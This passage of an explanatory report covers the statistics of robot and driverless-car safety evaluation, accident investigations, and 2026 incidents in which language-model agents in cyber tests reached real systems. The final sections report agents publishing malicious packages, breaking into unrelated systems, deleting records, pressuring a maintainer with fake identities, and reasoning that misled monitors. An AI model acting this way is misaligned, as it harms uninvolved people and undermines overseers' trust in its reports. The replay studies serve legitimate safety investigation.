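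A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting a limit on it, requires observing about 96 deaths ((1.96/0.2)²), or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Researchers therefore mostly compare fleets on injuries and airbag deployments, which are much more common.

### Blinded and randomised robot trials

Most robot studies are small. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals. Even Cowling's 930 attempts came to only about 11 per checkpoint.

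Small samples are not the only problem. A researcher who knows which policy is running may place the objects a little more helpfully for the favourite, and the light may change between the morning's policy and the afternoon's. At the Toyota Research Institute, the TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, used a procedure that guards against both:

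1. The evaluator sees the robot's camera view overlaid with a picture of the chosen starting arrangement, and moves the objects until the two match.
2. The robot runs each policy once from that arrangement, in random order. The evaluator does not know which policy is running.
3. The evaluator answers yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot grasped the apple.
4. The evaluator moves on to the next arrangement and repeats the process.

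The team tested whether a model trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then fine-tuned on a single task, works better than a model trained on that task alone. They ran 1,800 real trials, with 50 rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition. At a success rate near 50%, 50 rollouts give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and two policies have to differ by about 20 points before a simple test can distinguish them.

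On three real tasks from the original training data, the fine-tuned policy did significantly better on two, and the trials showed no significant difference between the policies on the third. In simulation, with 200 runs per combination, it did better on 3 of 16 tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 of 16 when the team changed the conditions. In 89 of 200 simulated runs of a cup-turning task, the fine-tuned policy never left its starting position, a failure like that of Cowling's robot arm.

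A second group of people rechecked 27% of the real rollouts and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them. Errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison between policies that succeed about half the time, but they would outnumber the real failures of a policy that fails 1% of the time.

The design is better suited to ranking policies than to certifying one. The team deliberately made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates around 50%, and notes that easier starting positions would raise every score. Their intervals also apply to only one trained version of each policy, so they exclude variation from retraining with a different random seed.

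### Stopping early and sharing the work

Researchers would like to stop a trial as soon as the answer is clear, but checking repeatedly with an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm. If they test at the 5% level five times during a trial and stop at the first significant result, two equally good policies will appear to differ about 14% of the time. A *sequential test* keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5% by using stricter thresholds at each check. The TRI LBM Team used one to compare success rates.

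Scoring partial progress further reduces the trials needed. A robot that grasps the apple and then drops it has done better than one that never moved, but both fail under pass-or-fail scoring. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a sequential test on graded scores that reduced the number of physical trials by about 45%. In one case, the test needed 18 trials to establish a difference that would have taken 80 with pass-or-fail scores. However, the graded score has to reflect what the auditor cares about, because a policy that often completes four of five steps can outscore one that finishes the task more often.

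RoboArena spreads its trials across seven institutions. Rooms, objects and evaluators differ between laboratories, so the ranking depends less on one team's set-up. Evaluators compare two policies at a time without knowing which is which. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* counts more than 600 real episodes in the project. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises RoboArena for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. Both matter even in a large project. If one policy wins 60 of 100 comparisons, its true win rate could be anywhere from 50% to 69%. An auditor also cannot tell from a win rate whether the better policy is good enough to use.

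Another approach is to send one policy to other laboratories. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) tested a picking policy ten times on each of 25 unfamiliar objects, across five rooms, and report a success rate of 83.2% ± 7.9%. The usual formula gives a margin of 4.6 points, but it assumes 250 independent trials, and ten attempts at the same object are not independent. The same policy succeeded in 70% to 83% of trials on three other robot arms. Hello Robot, UCLA and Ai2 ran some of the trials, although each has a researcher among the paper's authors.

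### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless taxis have a far larger record than the robots in these trials. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

The crash counts in the table are derived from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are calculated from these counts, assuming the human rate is exact. This assumption makes little difference because the human data cover billions of miles.

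| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reduction in crashes with injuries was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but 48% for rear-end collisions. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its fleet has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national death rate in RAND's calculation, about three people would have died if humans had driven the same distance.

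Waymo's researchers published earlier versions of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, one in 2024 covering 7.1 million miles and one in 2025 covering 56.7 million. Outside the company, the US insurers' safety institute IIHS found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years (Jang 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). This smaller reduction is consistent with Waymo's results because police-reportable crashes include many without injuries.

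### Objections to the comparison

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that whether a comparison of crashes per mile is valid depends on the human benchmark, the place and the driving conditions.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. For comparison, Waymo therefore takes human crash rates from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because nobody has the necessary data on human mileage. Its cities also have little snow. The adjustments make the comparison reasonable for the streets it covers but provide no evidence about freeways or winter roads.

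The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on existing traffic, and that no one knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance data partly address the concern about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

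US operators of driverless cars must report even slight contact that causes damage, while human drivers often don't report crashes at all. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human benchmark to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without any such correction.

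Jang also found that the federal data can mislead when serious crashes are selected by whether any vehicle was towed, because operators tow a driverless car whenever it cannot continue by itself, even if the damage is slight. Only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle needed one in 159. When Jang counted all tows, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the sample.

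Driverless cars also often have nobody inside to injure. The car was empty in about half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless ones and 66% of human ones. The driverless figure rises to 44% when the car had passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars cannot explain Waymo's airbag result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

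Waymo publishes analyses of data it collects itself. To support its results, it cites peer review and releases its mileage and the federal report number of every crash so that others can repeat the calculation. Outside researchers still depend on the company for the mileage. Operators also write the crash descriptions, and their wording can mislead. Contact data showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model given only the descriptions identified this in seven of them.

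Jang used the contact data to compare rear-end crashes. Human drivers hit the car ahead about as often as someone hits them from behind. Automated vehicles hit the car ahead only about once for every eight times they were hit from behind (a ratio of 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23). Jang found no sign that they were causing others to hit them by braking abruptly, which could also produce a low ratio. Waymo's smaller reduction in rear-end crashes is roughly what one would expect if its cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead but other drivers hit them about as often as they hit anyone else.

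The last objection is that people outside the car also affect its crash record. When a Waymo vehicle meets a confusing situation, it can request information from a remote worker. Waymo says that remote assistance has always been part of the design and that an independent audit found its practice in line with industry standards. The crash record therefore reflects the policy together with its maps, its remote staff and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. If Waymo halved the number of remote workers, the old record might no longer apply, even if the software stayed the same.

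These objections affect the size of Waymo's advantage more than its existence. None of the corrections comes close to eliminating the reduction of about 80% in injury and airbag crashes on the streets where the cars have driven.

### New software and new cities

A fleet's record covers many policies, because each software release can steer differently and so reach different situations. Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles and explains that splitting them by release would leave too few crashes in each group for a useful comparison. Recent miles make up a larger share of the total because the fleet has grown.

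Comparing a new release with human drivers takes much less driving than comparing it with earlier releases. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on these streets. By the 3/n rule, 14 million miles without such a crash would show with 95% confidence that a release has a lower rate. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so this would take less than four weeks if every car ran the new software. But Waymo's own rate is only about 0.011 per million miles, so showing that the new release is no worse than the old ones would take about 270 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Driving that far would take well over a year, and by then the company would probably have replaced the release.

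More common events give an earlier warning. At the pooled rate, the fleet would have about 12 crashes with an airbag deployment in ten weeks. If a release doubled the rate, the fleet would have about 23. An auditor would probably notice the increase, but only after about 11 extra crashes. Companies therefore also need evidence from simulation and track tests before a release.

A driving policy encounters different situations in a new city. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) published its first results for Atlanta, where its cars had 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles, both statistically significant differences. The cars had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that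 the cars have fewer serious-injury crashes.

The percentage reduction in crashes in one city is a poor forecast for another. For injury crashes, it ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human drivers have 2.5 per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.7 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates vary much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Similar results in five cities are some reason to expect a good result in a sixth, if it resembles them. But Waymo chose those cities, and a snowy city would be a much larger change than Atlanta was.

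### What the new UN rules require

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a driverless car before it has driven hundreds of millions of miles. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on cars that do all the driving themselves, at least in certain conditions. The rules come in two texts with similar technical content. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation is binding in places that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, which recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group, including the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into law.

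The binding text is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month. However, the United Nations notification (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

Both texts require a car to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. This is stricter than matching the average driver in Waymo's comparison, because a careful human is not drunk or looking at a phone. A fleet could have fewer crashes than average and still fail to meet this standard.

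Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) sets out the main requirements in the draft:

- *Safety management.* The manufacturer needs a system for managing safety from development to the end of the car's use, and auditors check it.
- *Credible tests.* The manufacturer has to show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are trustworthy.
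- *A safety case.* This is a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence.
- *Monitoring in service.* The manufacturer watches how the cars perform after approval and reports serious events.
- *Data storage.* Each car records safety-relevant data.

For example, a safety case might claim that the car avoids pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. The argument would divide this claim into seeing the pedestrian in time, deciding to brake, and stopping. The evidence could include millions of simulated encounters, a few hundred track tests with dummies to check the simulator, and road data on how often such encounters happen. Depending on the country, an approval authority or another assessor then reviews the argument.

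According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. This suits learned policies because developers could train a policy to pass a published list of track tests, and even after 100 passes in a row in one scenario, the failure rate could still be 3%. The disadvantage is that approval depends heavily on the assessor's ability to find gaps in the manufacturer's argument, using tests that the manufacturer mostly chose.

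The first version also leaves some matters open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists topics for future work, including remote assistance, which the original texts did not address, and system updates, which need more work on how to apply the rules. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA supports the rules but regards them as the start of a developing framework, not as final proof that the technology is safe. The United States had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving in force in May 2026. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that countries that signed the relevant agreement are expected to start adopting some or all of the template, or explain in writing why they cannot.

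## Investigations of accidents and incidents

Crash counts show how often a policy fails, but not how its decisions led to a particular failure. To find that out, investigators reconstruct the run from recordings, software logs and interviews. They often find that no single error was enough to cause the harm.

### The pedestrian death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The driving system was a chain of components that labelled each object, predicted its path and planned the car's movements. The chain as a whole was a policy because it turned sensor readings into actions. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US accident report, uses the car's data to reconstruct the crash.

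The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other", and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system ignored the object's past positions and started again.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
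|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
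| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian. It had no predicted path for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her label, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving sideways. Even when the label stayed the same, the system expected her to travel along the lane like a vehicle or a cyclist.

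Label accuracy alone would not show how much damage the label changes did. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 10 of 100 frames, so both are 90% accurate. If one makes all its errors in a row and gives the same wrong label each time, its label changes at most twice. If the other's errors are scattered, its label can change 20 times, and this system would lose the object's history each time.

The system then delayed braking for one second, a rule Uber's engineers had added because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and relied on the human operator to take over, but it did not alert the operator. By the end of the delay, the maximum braking the system allowed could no longer prevent a collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

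Removing the delay would not have been enough by itself. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it could increase braking by only 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Only 1.2 seconds remained.

The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, among other factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

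Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had involved a serious crash, the serious crash rate could still have been as high as six in 100,000 trips under the 3/n rule. The earlier trips also provided little evidence about this situation unless someone had crossed in the same way at night.

Two simulations tested what might have prevented the death. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, but this simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber's developers already knew about the crash when they finished that software, so this was not a held-out test.

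After the crash, Uber updated the system to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. Testing resumed on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

### What the Cruise car did after the first impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

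Cruise said in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was programmed to move out of traffic if it could. Moving is sensible after a minor collision with another vehicle but dangerous when a person may be under the car.

The wrong label caused further injury only because the car then moved. A test of how well the system detected pedestrians before a collision would not have covered the decision to move, because ordinary driving data almost never contain the situation that the first impact created. An auditor could have tested that decision by starting simulated runs just after a collision, with a person in different positions around and under the car, and checking whether the car moved.

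Cruise updated the software to keep the car stationary after this kind of collision. The case also shows how much investigators depend on the operator. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a penalty for incomplete reporting.

### School buses and a fix that did not hold

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The car had initially stopped, so it could have passed a test that ended with its first reaction.

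By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles in December. The district recorded more illegal passes after the update, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

One violation is enough to show that a fix is incomplete, but it takes longer to learn whether the fix helped. Suppose violations occur at random, averaging 1.5 a week. A fix that halves this rate would leave about three over the next four weeks, but there would be a 15% chance of three or fewer even without the fix. The auditor also needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered, since violations can fall during a school holiday or rise as the fleet grows.

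### Agent tests that reached real systems

The Tempe car was on a test drive when it killed someone. In 2026, tests of language-model agents also affected people who had no part in them. The agents were attempting cybersecurity exercises that required retrieving a secret piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

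In September, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to target.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies checking new packages. The model used credentials exposed by one of them to enter that company's database.
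- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise, because their names were nearly the same. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model lost access to its target when the test environment shut it down. It then broke into unrelated systems, and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work. It later entered an outside system and read one person's private information.

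In the last two cases, the set-up had a second fault. It gave the agent an impossible task and no working way to end it. When Anthropic reran the research model's case with a clear option to stop, the model gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test.

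The institute routinely gave agents internet access in its cyber tests so that they could download tools, and it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. Errors in some task instructions also made the exercise look impossible without exceeding its intended limits, but some agents exceeded those limits even with correct instructions. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch these runs live. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert.

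Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 11% to 35%. But one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a run could affect later ones. Unlike these runs, a test of an X-ray classifier on stored images cannot harm anyone or affect the next test.

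UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Anthropic has secured its environments, added monitoring and set requirements for outside partners who test its models without safeguards. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute simulated the whole exercise for a later model, so no action could reach a real system.

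### Replaying an incident

A recording shows what an agent did, but not whether it would have acted differently if one fact had changed. Investigators can test this by *replay*:

1. They choose a moment in the recorded run, usually just before a harmful action.
2. They copy the agent's input up to that moment and change one fact.
3. They let the model continue many times from the changed input, and many times from the original. A program invents the results of its tool calls, so that nothing reaches the outside world.
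4. They compare how often the harmful action follows in each case.

The method suits language-model agents because most of what determines their next action is text that investigators can copy and edit. Replaying a car crash, by contrast, requires a simulator that reproduces the road, the sensors and the other people.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the institute's most serious case from a summary of the run written just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real. In some replays, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns. In other replays, the researchers asked it directly whether an attack would be within the exercise and whether it would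 harm anyone.

With about four additions, the model began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%).

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

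The answers and the attacks came from separate replays, so a model that attacked had not necessarily reasoned about the harm first. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the replays with attacks included explicit reasoning about harm. Asking a model for its judgement is similar to an open-loop test, because it measures one answer to a question the auditor chose. A model can answer correctly when asked and still fail to apply that answer, or even raise the question, during a long task.

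Anthropic found a similar gap in its own Mythos 5 case. It showed separate copies of the model the tool results from the run, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence at only 1% of its actions. The same model could therefore classify the evidence correctly in isolation but misread it after hours of work on the task.

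Replays also helped to separate possible causes. In one set, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 11% of replays, rising to 88% when the evidence for this was stronger. It still acted against outside systems in about 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. For Opus 4.7, evidence that its target was a real business made no difference, but when a notice said that access was not permitted, it continued in 23% of replays instead of 69%.

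These results changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, the company had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that their targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The same reasoning can mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% without it.

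Replays also have weaknesses. The earlier misconduct stays in the model's input and may make further misconduct more likely, just as earlier errors made later errors more likely in experiments by Sinha and colleagues. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Invented tool results may also look artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

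### From one case to a rate

A single run can mislead about how a model usually behaves. The internal research model stopped its attack in one run when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. Alternatively, it might never stop in the other 94.5% of replays. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

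Investigators mostly choose cases because something serious happened, so their reports leave out the runs in which the same fault did no harm. Suppose an auditor reads ten crash reports and finds that an object's label kept changing in eight of them. To learn whether these changes make a crash more likely, the auditor also has to examine a sample of ordinary runs. If labels keep changing in 80% of safe encounters too, the reports provide no evidence that the changes increase the risk.

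The set of known cases also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but it relied on automated screening, which can also miss cases.

In hindsight, one cause can look decisive when several were necessary. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the Tempe crash or make it less severe, and Volvo's emergency braking might also have prevented it. That does not make the operator's inattention or the disabled braking the whole cause, or mean that correcting either would prevent the next crash. A fix can also create new risks. Uber had introduced the braking delay to prevent false alarms. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then its cars were driving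 at no more than 25 mph.

Auditors can build a test around the mechanism found in a case and measure how often it recurs. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises with varied details to look for the conduct they had seen in July. Anthropic built a similar test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures can be used to compare models, but they do not estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the program running the test was designed to provoke misconduct. Anthropic also does not know how often users give its models an impossible task with unclear limits.
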